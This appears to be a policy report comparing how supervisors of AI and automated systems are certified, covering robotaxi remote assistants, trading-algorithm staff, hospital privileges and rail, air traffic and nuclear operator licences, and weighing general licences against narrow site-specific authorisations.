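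She has since qualified as a remote operator who can manage several vehicles from an operations centre, in preparation for when no operator needs to be on board. The Straits Times does not report who issued the qualification, what the test involved, how many vehicles it covers or whether it expires. At ComfortDelGro, a fleet manager already oversees five vehicles and 12 safety operators from a control centre, but he has far more help than a remote operator of unstaffed shuttles would have, because there is a person in each vehicle.

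Remote operators who previously supervised from inside the vehicle have the advantage of having watched the same system make mistakes at close range. But an employer could wrongly take their skill at watching one vehicle as evidence that they can divide their attention between several, or decide which of two simultaneous problems is more urgent. A certificate for remote work should test these abilities separately, and it is unclear whether Singapore's does.

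### What companies have told Congress

Waymo, Tesla and Aurora had built their own schemes before California's rules took effect. California requires a separate certificate for each type of request, which closely resembles Waymo's existing practice, so the rules may have changed little for the largest operator. But they prevent a less careful competitor from putting new staff on live requests without assessing them.

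Where these staff work became a political issue in February 2026, when Waymo told a Senate hearing that it has remote assistants in the Philippines. In written answers to Senator Markey, Waymo and its competitors described the training of remote staff much better than the results of that training.

A company could report how many trainees fail, how often assistants give wrong advice, and whether the error rate differs between its sites in the United States and abroad. The comparison between sites would be directly relevant to the dispute over foreign staff. California requires companies to submit an outline and a description of the training course, but its section on assistants does not require any of these numbers.

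### The dispute over staff abroad

Critics of overseas assistance, including Senator Markey, doubt that someone across the Pacific can safely advise a car on an American street. They worry that the assistant may not know the roads, that a foreign licence may not show knowledge of American traffic law, and that distance may delay the video.

Waymo's main reply is that its assistants only advise the car and do not drive it. California has accepted much of this reasoning. The California DMV dropped the permit for assistants because the vehicle keeps continuous control of the driving. The department has also confirmed to the California State Assembly that a licence from another country counts as valid, which allows assistants to work from outside the United States.

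The reply works best against the worry about delay. A lag that would be dangerous for someone steering matters less to someone telling a stationary car which way to go round an obstacle, although the scene can still change before the advice arrives. The reply is weaker against the worry about unfamiliar roads, because an assistant can misread a scene without steering. Suppose a car stops at a row of cones and needs an assistant to tell it whether the lane beyond them is open. An assistant who does not recognise how the local fire department closes a street might say yes, and the car might not detect the mistake, since it needed help judging the lane in the first place.

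But an assistant in Michigan may know no more about San Francisco's roads than one in Manila, and California's rules allow both to work without having seen the city. A well-trained Filipino assistant who handles San Francisco requests every night probably knows the city's streets better than an American who joined last week. If local knowledge is the concern, the remedy would be to test all assistants for it, wherever they work.

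The objection to foreign licences is somewhat stronger. A driving licence shows that someone has learned one country's traffic rules, and the Philippines has different signs, driving habits and licensing tests. Waymo therefore trains its staff there in American road rules, and California requires the company to assess their knowledge of the automated system. California's regulations do not expressly require an assessment of the state's traffic law, which it would ordinarily assume that someone with a Californian licence knows. By accepting foreign licences, the DMV has removed the only qualification that might have guaranteed this knowledge.

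The critics' strongest argument is about accountability. After a crash, police in San Francisco can interview a local assistant much more easily than one abroad, and a court can compel the local one to testify. The state has little leverage over a foreign assistant because it cannot suspend a licence that another government issued, and it has no separate permit for assistants that it could revoke. The individual permit that San Francisco proposed would have given the state some control without requiring companies to hire only Americans.

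The main reply does not apply to remote drivers, because they do drive. California does not expressly require them to be in the United States either. However, they must have no more than one violation point under California's system, and the company must enrol them in the programme that reports changes to their driving record. These requirements seem hard to apply to someone whose entire driving record is held in another country. In practice, the permit may therefore limit remote driving from abroad more than the text on licences suggests.

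The table compares the schemes. "Not reported" means that the companies' public accounts leave the point open.

| Role | Issuer | Scope | Test | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: test driver | State permit; the company certifies competence | The company's test vehicles | Company training; no state examination | No term given for the personal permit; continuous eligibility and record alerts |
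| California: remote driver | State permit; the company certifies for tasks | Each type of driving task | Company assessment with no set pass mark; federal standards for heavy lorries | No term given for the personal permit; continuous eligibility and record alerts |
| California: remote assistant | The company | Each type of request | Company assessment with no set pass mark | No set term; immediate removal if no longer eligible |
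| Germany: technical supervisor | No separate state licence for the role | Driverless vehicles in approved operating areas | Technical diploma and training on the system | No personal permit to renew |
| Germany: remote driver | Ordinary driving licence plus specific training | Remote driving of that class of vehicle | Driving test and specific training | The ordinance itself is a five-year trial |
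| Japan: specified automated operation supervisor | The company appoints and trains | The service that the company's permit covers | No driving test | No personal permit to renew |
| Singapore: safety operator | Not reported | The company's shuttles, with the operator on board | Three weeks' to a month's training; final test not reported | Not reported |
| Singapore: remote operator | Not reported | Several vehicles from an operations centre; maximum not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

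## How do finance and medicine authorise people to supervise algorithms?

In finance and medicine, the supervised system is usually software, and many of the supervisors already belong to a regulated profession. American securities rules require certain people who work with trading algorithms to pass an exam. British rules require employers to vouch for such people every year, although the regulators proposed abolishing this requirement in October 2026. American hospitals look more closely at each doctor's work, authorising doctors for particular procedures and reviewing their first few cases. But few hospitals, if any, seem to have extended this practice to AI tools.

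### The American trading examination

FINRA oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the SEC, the federal securities regulator. Since January 2017, it has required additional people who work on trading algorithms to register as "Securities Traders", which means passing an examination called the Series 57. According to FINRA's *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons* (2016), the rule covers anyone at a firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm, and anyone who supervises or directs that work day to day.

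That kind of supervisor manages developers and may never watch the algorithm trade. Under an older requirement, anyone responsible for monitoring or reviewing an algorithm's performance must also be a Securities Trader, even if the firm bought the algorithm off the shelf and never changed it.

The rule covers algorithms that generate or route orders for shares, share options or convertible debt. It does not cover a system, such as an AI model, that only recommends trades and cannot place the orders, however heavily the person entering them relies on it. That person may still have to register for other reasons.

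A team's lead developer must register, but a junior developer normally does not have to. Changing the benchmark a strategy follows counts as a significant modification, while switching data suppliers generally does not. FINRA wants each firm to have one or more registered people who understand both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the product will comply with the rules.

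The FINRA examination has 50 multiple-choice questions, mostly about trading rules and order handling. It does not ask candidates to read code or explain their own firm's algorithm, so it cannot establish that they understand the algorithm. FINRA has a more modest hope for registration, which is that people will have "a basic level of familiarity with the regulatory obligations of the firm".

Registration has other effects that may matter more than the examination. It brings continuing-education requirements, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *FINRA adopts rule relating to algorithmic trading strategies*. It also gives FINRA the power to discipline the people behind a non-compliant algorithm, according to National Law Review. The firm must also assign each lead developer to a registered supervisor, who can come from the trading side if the developer's usual manager is not registered.

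When a trader changes firms, the new firm has to register the trader again, but the trader normally doesn't have to retake the examination if the gap between registrations is under two years. The new registration looks the same as the old one, even though what the trader knew about the old firm's algorithms may be of little use at the new firm.

On 1 August 2012, a technician at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Obsolete code on that server then sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Even under the later rule, the technician would probably not have had to register, because FINRA generally treats installing an algorithm in a firm's systems as separate from developing it.

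Before the market opened, Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms and staff did not generally read them, a problem that passing the Series 57 exam would have done little to fix.

### The British certificate

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lists eight kinds of role in which people could do significant harm, including algorithmic trading. It leaves firms to certify the people in these roles and sets no examination for supervising algorithms. *The Certification Regime*, an FCA publication, says that a firm must certify someone on appointment and at least once a year afterwards.

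The FCA defines the algorithmic trading role by the decisions a person makes. The role covers anyone who approves the deployment of an algorithm or of a change to one, decides whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations, or has significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of its compliance. Using an existing algorithm on a new exchange counts as a deployment, so a certified person has to approve it.

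Under this definition, when a junior and a senior employee both approve the same aspect of an algorithm, normally only the senior one needs a certificate. But if the firm's procedures let the senior employee sign without reviewing the junior's decision in detail, both need one.

The British and American rules therefore cover different people. A programmer who devises a strategy must register in the United States but needs no British certificate for writing it. At Knight, British rules would have required a certificate for whoever approved the new code. The American rules also cover the person who monitors an algorithm, whereas this British role is for the person in charge of the monitoring. A trader who does the monitoring might still need a British certificate for another role, such as trading with the firm's own money.

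Before issuing a certificate, the firm must be satisfied that the person is "fit and proper" for the role. The FCA's *SYSC 27 Senior managers and certification regime* tells firms to consider whether the person has the qualifications, training, competence and personal characteristics that its rules require. The assessment also covers integrity, reputation and financial soundness. Of the schemes described so far, this is the most serious attempt to check what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. But an honest, solvent person can still fail to notice that an algorithm is malfunctioning, and the FCA sets no practical test of whether they would notice.

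The certificate must state which parts of the firm's business the person will be involved in. It lasts at most 12 months and can be an email or a passage in the annual appraisal. Since April 2026 the FCA has expected renewals to be less detailed than first assessments, because a firm should not wait until the end of the year to reassess anyone whose job changes substantially.

This arrangement has the same conflict of interest as any authorisation by an employer. The FCA reduces it somewhat by making a named senior manager responsible for the firm's certification process.

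The regime also has a geographical gap that recalls the dispute over Waymo's agents in the Philippines. With some exceptions, it covers a British firm's staff only if they work from a British office or deal with a client in Britain. A manager in Singapore who oversees the monitoring of a London bank's algorithms but has no contact with clients in Britain may not need a certificate for that work.

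The certificate does not carry over when a person changes firm. The new employer has to make its own assessment, for which it must obtain references from previous employers, who must reply within four weeks. It can therefore learn of past bad conduct, whereas a new employer of a remote assistant in California might not.

### The plan to abolish it

On 22 October 2026 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, proposed to end the certification regime. Firms would no longer have to identify certification roles, certify the people in them or obtain references for them, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). The wider regime covers about 139,000 people, and Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports an expected saving of £133 million a year from ending certification.

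A person who approves or monitors trading algorithms would no longer need a certificate for that work. Firms would still have to employ competent staff, and the FCA's conduct rules would still bind the people who now hold certificates. A firm would check someone's honesty and competence on appointment and whenever it had reason to. Banks and insurers would also have to take reasonable steps to fill these roles with people of good repute and integrity.

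Ending the references seems a greater loss than ending the annual certificate. The certificate largely records what an employer already knows about its own staff, whereas a reference gives the next employer information it may have no other way to get. Firms could still ask for references, as Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026) notes, but they would no longer have to.

DLA Piper's *Senior Managers And Certification Regime Reform* (2026) reports that the regulators want to keep approving chief operations officers in advance, partly because of the operational risks from frontier AI systems. In effect, they would vet the executive responsible for operations and leave the firm to choose the people who oversee each algorithm.

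None of this is final. As recently as April 2026 the FCA (2026) mentioned plans for "a more proportionate replacement" for certification, and it is still asking whether to keep some of the roles and references. According to Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026), the regime is unlikely to survive. The change depends on a bill that had reached the House of Commons by late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the regulators expect the new rules to take effect in the second half of that year. Until then, firms must keep issuing certificates.

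### Licences and privileges in medicine

An American doctor's licence comes from a state medical board and covers medicine in general, so in principle it allows a dermatologist to remove a gallbladder. Hospitals prevent this by requiring privileges, which are permissions to perform specific procedures or kinds of care there. Federal rules require hospitals that treat Medicare patients to match each surgeon's privileges to the surgeon's competence and to keep a list of those privileges.

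A doctor who joins a hospital asks for the privileges they want. The hospital confirms the doctor's licence and training with the bodies that issued them, because applicants sometimes exaggerate or forge their records. It must also consult the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. Senior doctors review the file and make a recommendation, and the hospital's governing body decides.

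The new privileges begin with a period of closer review. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, calls this a focused professional practice evaluation. A colleague may watch the doctor operate, read the records of the first patients or ask other staff how the doctor works. Experienced surgeons who move from another hospital are also reviewed, because the new hospital has not yet evaluated their work.

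After that, the hospital continues to collect information about each doctor, such as complication rates and unplanned returns to theatre. If the figures look bad, it can return the doctor to closer review or restrict the privileges. The Joint Commission's rules also require it to decide at least every three years whether to renew the privileges, and some states require a decision at least every two.

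A doctor's privileges do not transfer to another hospital, although the licence remains valid throughout the state. But if a hospital restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days because of poor care, it must report this to the federal register, where the next hospital will find it. For doctors who treat patients remotely, such as radiologists who read scans at night for several hospitals, a hospital may rely on the checks that their home institutions have already made.

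### Robotic surgery

When surgical robots were introduced, hospitals had to decide how to authorise experienced surgeons to use an unfamiliar machine. They now face much the same problem with AI. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves instruments inside the patient. The best-known robot, the da Vinci, follows the surgeon's hands and makes no decisions, so the surgeon is operating it rather than supervising an AI system.

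The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the da Vinci surgical robot for general keyhole surgery in 2000. The FDA regulates the device but does not certify surgeons to use it, and state medical boards issue no licence for robotic surgery, so hospitals decide who may use it. A typical hospital requires a surgeon to hold privileges for the same operation without the robot, take the manufacturer's course, practise on a simulator, and perform a few operations while a proctor, a surgeon experienced with the robot, watches. Many hospitals also set a minimum number of operations a year. The numbers differ between hospitals, so a surgeon who qualifies at one may not qualify at another in the same city.

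In 2008 a urologist in Washington state used a da Vinci robot to remove a patient's prostate. It was his first robotic operation without a proctor, after two with one. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, had advised surgeons against operating on obese patients, and this patient was obese. The urologist eventually had to switch to open surgery, and the patient suffered severe complications.

The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, as well as the surgeon, of the robot's dangers. It reasoned partly that the hospital decides who may use the machine and needs to know the risks to decide sensibly. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI. If a vendor explains a tool's weaknesses only to the radiologists who use it, the hospital cannot tell what their training should include or which scans a beginner should avoid.

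### What each design certifies

| | FINRA registration | British certificate | Medical licence | Hospital privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FINRA, on the firm's application | The firm | State medical board | The hospital's governing body |
| Main evidence | Examination pass | The firm's judgement of character and competence | Degree, examinations and supervised training | Verified record, then review of actual cases |
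| Scope | Trading in general | A role at one firm | Medicine in general | Named procedures at one hospital |
| What moves to a new employer | The examination pass | References from past employers | The licence, within the state | Reports of serious restrictions |

An examination holds everyone to the same standard, which an employer cannot lower to fill a vacancy. For example, the Series 57 ensures that the person watching an algorithm knows what market manipulation is, a check that a firm in a hurry might otherwise skip. However, it provides hardly any evidence about how that person will react when the algorithm goes wrong.

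A judgement of character addresses a different danger, that the person notices a problem and hides it to protect a bonus. It can draw on years of conduct that no examiner sees. But it is the easiest of these designs to reduce to a formality, because an employer can renew a certificate by email and no outsider checks the result.

Observing people's performance comes closest to testing the skill in question, but it covers few cases. A surgeon who causes a serious complication in one operation in ten has about a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of completing three observed operations without one. A good proctor also learns from watching the surgeon's technique, but three operations are still a small sample.

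The problem is worse for someone who supervises an AI tool, because the observer needs to see how they respond to its errors. Suppose a tool misreads 2 per cent of scans. There is about a 36 per cent chance that it would make no errors in 50 observed scans, and the observer would then learn nothing about whether the radiologist catches errors. A hospital that copied the proctoring system for AI would need to observe far more cases or choose cases that the tool gets wrong.

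### Do hospitals grant privileges for AI?

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. The guidance is addressed to organisations. Its recommendations include that hospitals set up a governance structure for AI, monitor the quality of their tools and report safety problems. It also recommends that staff receive training suited to their roles and general education about AI. It does not call for hospitals to test each clinician on a tool or grant a privilege to use it.

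The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors, said in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for the care they give. This position treats using AI as part of ordinary practice under the existing licence. The American College of Radiology started an AI recognition programme the same year, but it recognises imaging departments and practices rather than individual radiologists.

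American medicine has a precedent for something stricter. Under federal rules, doctors must have eight hours of training in a new kind of mammography before they interpret its images independently. The rule covers the technology that produces the images, so it does not apply to AI software that marks suspicious areas on them. Yet clinicians in experiments have followed wrong AI advice, which suggests that such software may change the doctor's task as much as a new machine does.

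A pilot in Utah requires the software itself to complete supervised first cases. In the trial, which began in January 2026, an AI system renews prescriptions, and doctors must review its first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before it can act alone. Some scholars propose going further and licensing the AI.

Hospitals have good practical reasons to hesitate. A large hospital may use dozens of AI tools, some of them built into its record system, and a separate privilege for each would produce thousands of combinations of tool and clinician. Vendors also update their software, so a radiologist might have proved competent with a version that no longer exists. A hospital can easily count how often a radiologist overrides a tool, but the count alone does not show whether the overrides were right.

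These objections are weaker against a privilege limited to the riskiest uses. Many hospitals already grant a bundle of routine privileges to everyone in a specialty and require a separate application for unusual or dangerous procedures. They could likewise include the use of software that drafts letters for a doctor to check in the routine bundle, and require a separate privilege to oversee a tool that rules out strokes without a second reader. That privilege could be based on cases in which the tool is known to have failed.

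## Should the certificate be a general licence or tied to one setting?

A radiologist who changes hospitals keeps her medical licence but has to apply for new privileges. Supervisors of AI systems could similarly hold a general licence for the knowledge that stays useful in any job and a narrower authorisation for the rest. Europe's railways and air traffic control already work this way, but an operator's licence at an American nuclear plant is valid only where the operator works. How much belongs in the general licence depends on how well skill at supervising one AI system carries over to another, which is still an open question.

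### The case for a general licence

A general licence saves training time when people change jobs. In an invented example, a supervisor needs 200 hours of general training, on how AI systems fail and how to monitor them, and 40 hours on the particular system. Someone who works for four employers that don't recognise each other's courses would train for 4 × 240 = 960 hours. With a portable licence, the total would be 200 + 4 × 40 = 360 hours. But if the general part took 40 hours and the specific part 200, the licence would save only 120 hours over the same career. The argument from mobility therefore depends on most of the skill being general.

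A common syllabus can also include things that an employer has little reason to teach. A company that trains people on its own tool will probably cover that tool's known faults and skip those of competitors' tools, even though the next update to its own tool might introduce one of them. After an accident at one company, the body that sets a common examination can add the lesson to the syllabus for everybody.

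A portable certificate may also make supervisors more willing to use their authority. Someone whose certificate ends with the job has more to lose by stopping a profitable system than someone who could do the same work elsewhere next month. This is only an argument from incentives, and an employer has other ways to punish a supervisor who stops the system too often, such as bad shifts or a poor reference. Still, it is a reason for someone outside the company to issue at least part of the certificate.

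A licensing authority can keep a public register whether it issues general licences or narrow authorisations. Such a register would help the next employer of a dismissed remote assistant in California. The American nuclear regulator now collects lists of people who hold narrow authorisations from some plants.

### The case for a narrow authorisation

AI systems that do the same job can fail in different ways. One tool for reading head scans might miss small bleeds, while another marks harmless calcium deposits as bleeds. A radiologist who has learned to recheck the first tool's negative results would not catch the second tool's false positives by doing the same.

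The old habit is merely unhelpful in that example, but it can also be dangerous. Waymo's cars may reject an agent's advice, while Tesla's operators can send direct commands. An agent who moved from Waymo to Tesla might still assume that the car will reject a bad suggestion, and long experience at Waymo would make that assumption harder to drop.

A narrow authorisation also allows a better test. The examiner can use the real screens and procedures, and cases that the system has got wrong. An examination for everyone who supervises medical AI can't do this, so it tends to cover principles.

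Tying a certificate to one setting is difficult because a setting can be defined by the system, site, task or employer, and a certificate may be limited to one of these but not the others. California's certificates for remote staff cover a task at one company, in any city. Airline pilots hold type ratings, which cover an aircraft design and are valid at any airline, though a new employer still trains its pilots in its own procedures. For AI, certifiers would also have to decide which software updates create a new system. If every update did, no certificate would last long, but if none did, a certificate could still be valid after everything its holder had learned about the system's faults was out of date.

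Much of this disagreement is empirical. A researcher could have the same supervisors check two different systems with known errors, then compare their scores. If the people who caught most errors on one system also did so on the other, an employer could learn a lot from a general licence. If the two scores were barely related, the employer could learn little from it beyond the holder's knowledge of the syllabus.

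### The "AI driver's licence"

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a policy proposal written when GPT-4o was among the most capable models, describes a licence that is about as general as possible. Everyone who uses an "advanced" AI system would need one, and the proposal suggests using the AI Act's high-risk category to decide which systems count. An international body such as ISO would set the requirements. Independent organisations would issue the licences, governments would audit them, and deployers would have to check that their users were licensed. Applicants would take an online course and an examination, lasting five to twelve hours in total. The licence would be permanent unless new models made the course out of date.

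The proposal concerns users and aims mainly to prevent misuse. It rejects separate classes of licence, like those for cars and lorries, for two reasons. Types of AI model are replaced so quickly that a class for each would soon be obsolete. And research on American gun laws found that rules about who may own a gun work better than rules about which guns people may own.

The second reason hardly applies to supervisors. Gun laws of this kind work by keeping weapons away from dangerous people, whereas a deployer chooses its supervisors and mostly has to worry that they will miss something. The analogy is weak even for users, because the proposal cites a link between background checks and a 15 per cent drop in homicides but leaves background checks out of the AI licence, on the grounds that they would cost too much and slow its introduction. The licence would require only a short course, which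 would not stop a determined criminal.

The first reason carries over better. Certificates for particular kinds of model would go out of date, which is a good argument for putting lasting knowledge in a general licence. But supervisors still have to learn how the current system fails. Twelve hours is not long to cover uses as different as recruitment and face recognition. ComfortDelGro spends three weeks training its safety operators on one kind of shuttle.

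The proposal also predicts that the cheapest and most convenient licences will win the most customers, and describes this as an advantage because it would help the scheme spread. For supervisors it would be a serious flaw, because issuers could attract candidates by making the examination easier, and employers with vacancies to fill would have no reason to complain. The government's audits would have to check the standard required to pass as well as the paperwork.

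Two of its ideas do suit supervisors. Deployers would have to check a person's licence before giving them access, and investigators could consult a register of licence holders after an incident. The proposal also acknowledges that some licences, such as those for florists, mainly keep out competitors and raise prices. A long compulsory course for people who check low-risk AI output could do the same.

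Driving licences are starting to cover the supervision of automation. Under EU rules that entered into force in November 2025, learner drivers will have to study and be tested on driver-assistance systems such as lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane (European Parliament, 2025).

A general licence works well for ordinary driving because basic controls, such as the brake pedal, are standard across cars. Lane-centring systems vary more because each manufacturer decides when the system switches off and how it warns the driver. Learners benefit from knowing that these systems fail, but they can't learn in advance how the one in their next car will fail.

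### Two-part licences in rail and air traffic control

Directive 2007/59/EC requires European train drivers to hold two documents. The first is a licence from a national authority, which confirms that the driver is medically fit and has the required education and general professional knowledge. It belongs to the driver and is valid throughout the EU. The second is a certificate from the employer, which lists the routes the driver may use and the trains they may drive there.

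The division follows from what drivers have to know. Signalling principles and the basics of braking are useful everywhere. But a fast train can need more than a kilometre to stop, so drivers must know the line because they often have to brake for things they cannot yet see.

When a driver changes employer, the licence stays valid but the certificate lapses. The driver is entitled to a certified copy of the certificate and to the records of their training and experience, which the new employer must take into account before issuing its own certificate.

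The directive also lets drivers work on a line they have no certificate for in exceptional cases, such as a diversion, if a colleague who has one sits alongside. A similar rule could help AI deployers by letting an experienced supervisor start work at a new site before being authorised to work there alone.

Under Regulation (EU) 2015/340, air traffic controllers have one licence with several entries. A rating shows the kind of control work the holder is qualified for, such as guiding aircraft towards an airport by radar. A unit endorsement names the sectors or working positions the holder may staff at one control centre or tower. A controller who moves from Madrid to Lisbon keeps the licence and the rating, but has to train on Lisbon's traffic and pass an assessment before working there without an instructor.

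In rail, the employer issues the document tied to one setting, while in air traffic control the national authority enters the endorsement on the licence. So a certificate can be specific to one workplace without the employer issuing it. This matters for AI because many arguments against narrow authorisations are really objections to employers judging their own staff. A public authority could endorse someone's licence for one hospital's scanning tool, if it were willing to pay for the assessors.

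Both industries had already sorted their work into recognised kinds before they divided up the licence. AI supervision has no equivalent of a controller's rating yet. Dividing the certificate by supervising role might work better than the more obvious division by industry, such as medical AI or financial AI, because someone who is good at reviewing single decisions may be poor at continuous monitoring, even with the same tool.

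### The nuclear operator's individual licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses operators at existing reactors individually under rules known as Part 55. According to eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, the government's online text of the rules, people can't apply on their own. The plant that will employ them has to request the examination in writing and show that it needs another operator.

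The examination for reactor operators tests both general and plant-specific knowledge. The written part can include the physics of fission and heat transfer as well as the plant's own components and emergency procedures. The operating test includes a walk through the plant and usually a session on a simulator. Applicants must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, at the plant or on a simulator that copies it. A simulator used for these changes must reproduce the plant's most recent load of fuel, because the fuel affects how the reactor responds. Hardly any AI supervisors train on anything so close to the current version of the system they supervise.

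The plant may write both parts of the examination and mark the written part if the NRC approves the papers, but the NRC issues the licence. The licence covers only the plant and controls named on it, and it ends when the operator leaves the job.

Even here, some experience transfers. The NRC may waive the examination for someone who has extensive recent experience operating a comparable plant safely and has learned the new plant's procedures. This is a little like a portable licence, except that the regulator decides each case and the operator cannot count on a waiver.

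### The nuclear "general license"

The NRC has created a second kind of licence for plants licensed under Part 53, a newer set of rules that became final in March 2026. Part 53 divides plants into two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can deal with accidents without relying on anyone to take the right action. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", and its operators still need individual licences. The NRC decides which class a plant belongs to when it licenses the plant.

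eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a "general license" to anyone at a self-reliant plant whose job may involve handling the controls, so operators there do not apply for one. The NRC already used the term this way for much smaller matters. For example, a shop that installs an exit sign lit by tritium, a radioactive gas, needs no licence of its own because a rule grants one to everyone who owns such a sign.

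A reactor operator's general licence is valid only at the plant or plants where the operator works, and the operator must first pass an examination. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires the employer to set, run and mark it. The NRC must approve the examination programme in advance, including the criteria for passing, and may send someone to watch. The employer must keep the candidates' answers so that inspectors can check the marking.

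This differs from Waymo's or Tesla's in-house certification mainly in the regulator's access. The employer has the same interest in passing its own trainees, but it cannot quietly lower the pass mark. It must also send the NRC its operators' names every year, and the NRC can suspend any operator's licence.

| Document | Who grants it | Where it is valid | After a change of employer |
|---|---|---|---|
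| Train driver's licence | National authority | Throughout the EU, together with a certificate | Stays valid |
| Train driver's certificate | Employer | Named routes and trains | Lapses, but counts as evidence |
| Air traffic controller's rating | National authority | Throughout the EU, together with an endorsement | Stays valid |
| Air traffic controller's unit endorsement | National authority | Named positions at one unit | The new unit requires its own |
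| Nuclear individual licence (Part 55) | NRC, person by person | The plant or plants named in it | Ends; the NRC may waive a new examination |
| Nuclear general licence (Part 53) | NRC, by rule | The employer's plant or plants | Ends there; a new post needs its own qualification |

### Why the regulator relaxed the grant, and who objected

NRC (2026) explains its reasons in replies to public comments on the draft rules. The test is whether safety relies on the operator, and a high degree of automation is not enough. One commenter asked the NRC to add "digital software/controls" to the ways a plant may meet one of the safety criteria. The NRC refused because it wanted very robust protections, such as inherent features of the design, though elsewhere it does allow automation to contribute to meeting the criteria.

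The same test would be useful for sorting AI systems. A robotaxi may drive itself nearly all the time, but if it needs a person's judgement to get past an obstacle safely, it relies on that person for safety. By the NRC's reasoning, that person would need the stricter kind of licence.

Some commenters thought the new licence too lax. One argued that these operators would not hold a licence from the NRC, and that they should be licensed and medically checked like other operators. The NRC answered that they do hold a licence, although they receive no letter confirming it, and that strict medical checks make little sense for people who have no part in keeping the plant safe. That answer is sound provided the NRC has classified the plant correctly. If it has not, the error affects both the plant's design and the operators' licences.

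Others found it too strict. One commenter asked why operators must train on an elaborate simulator if they have no safety role, and suggested putting them under the ordinary training rules for plant staff. The NRC objected that it does not approve those training programmes in advance. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, doubted that the new licence would save much work. The NRC replied that the licence would not require application forms, renewals or medical examinations, and estimated savings of about $2 million for a plant.

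Hybrid Power Technologies went further in its comments and asked the NRC to accept employers' own certification of their operators. The NRC replied that this would be illegal, since the Atomic Energy Act requires it to set uniform conditions for licensing operators. In practice the two positions differ less than they seem to, because the employer does nearly all the work either way. But under the NRC's version an outsider approves the standard and can take the licence away. California gave up both powers when it dropped permits for remote assistants.

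The Institute also asked for operators' licences to cover a reactor design, so that one operator could run identical plants in different places from a central control room. The NRC agreed that operators may hold a licence for several comparable plants, even distant ones, if the same company holds the licences for all of them. But it would not license people for a design regardless of employer, because two companies with the same reactor may differ in their training, procedures and chains of command. The same problem arises with certifying someone for a vendor's AI product. Two hospitals might buy the same tool, but one might let a radiologist suspend it immediately while the other requires a call to the IT department.

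### General in grant, narrow in reach

The word "general" has two meanings in these debates. It can mean that an authority grants a licence to a whole group at once, without individual applications, or that the licence is valid in many settings. A doctor's licence is valid in many settings, but it takes years to earn and the medical board grants it to one person at a time. The new nuclear licence requires no application, but it isn't valid at other plants.

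Keeping the two apart would let a state license the people who supervise AI by rule, avoiding most of the burden that put California off individual permits for remote assistants. The state could approve each company's examination, give everyone who passes a licence for work at that company, collect their names once a year and suspend anyone who proved dangerous.

The NRC could use this light procedure because it first checks that the plant is safe without the operator. Robotaxi companies similarly say that their cars ignore dangerous advice, but a regulator would have to verify this claim before relying on it, and again after major software updates. If the claim failed that check, the assistants would need closer individual checks.

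### Which design suits which work

The more alike the workplaces are, the more a general licence can cover. The whole job has to be alike, including the screens, the procedures and the authority to intervene. A chain of twelve clinics that use the same tool in the same way could reasonably share one authorisation, but two neighbouring hospitals that use the same tool under different rules probably could not.

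When mistakes could have severe consequences, there is good reason to require the narrow part, because the issuer then needs evidence about the actual job. The case for a public minimum is also stronger, since the people harmed are often outsiders who had no say in how the employer trained its staff. Dangerous work therefore usually warrants both parts, while neither is likely to be worth the trouble for software that drafts routine letters.

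General competence, which includes knowing when to ask for help, may be enough for a supervisor who has a day to decide, because there is time to read the manual or call a colleague who knows the system. A supervisor with ten seconds must already know that particular system. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted the NRC to count a plant as self-reliant if it could go without human action for a fixed period, and suggested 72 hours. The NRC thought any such number arbitrary, and requires the plant to reach a safe end state without depending on anyone. A rule giving supervisors of AI systems "at least 30 seconds to respond" would face the same objection, since 30 seconds is ample for someone supervising a stopped car but too short for a trader who must first find out which of eight servers is malfunctioning.

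Narrow authorisations require frequent retraining when systems change quickly. If a vendor updates a system every month and each update requires two days of retraining, a supervisor spends 24 days a year in training, roughly a tenth of the working year. A general licence avoids this retraining only because it doesn't cover the changes. Air traffic control has a better compromise, in which controllers take conversion training when their working environment changes significantly. For AI, the deployer would have to retrain supervisors when an update changes how the system fails, and somebody would have to test each update to find out whether it does.

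The size of the workforce affects what an issuer can afford. If a good examination costs €500,000 to develop, the cost per candidate is €50 with 10,000 candidates, but €25,000 for a specialised system with 20 supervisors. Small groups will have to rely on observation by colleagues and whatever general licence their members already hold.

A common examination followed by a short authorisation for each company's system would suit robotaxi assistants, because there are many of them, they do similar tasks at every company, and they work under time pressure on software that changes often. A national examination in supervising trading algorithms would be of little use to the five people who watch one bank's algorithm. They need to know that particular algorithm, and the bank needs someone other than their manager to confirm that they do.

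## How much should local knowledge count against general competence?

If a certificate has a general part and a local part, the local part should carry most weight when an AI system often fails in ways peculiar to one site and its supervisor has no time to look anything up. Ports and aviation regulators have long demanded local knowledge, usually by requiring a certain number of trips, but there is little evidence on whether these requirements prevent accidents.

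### Four kinds of local knowledge

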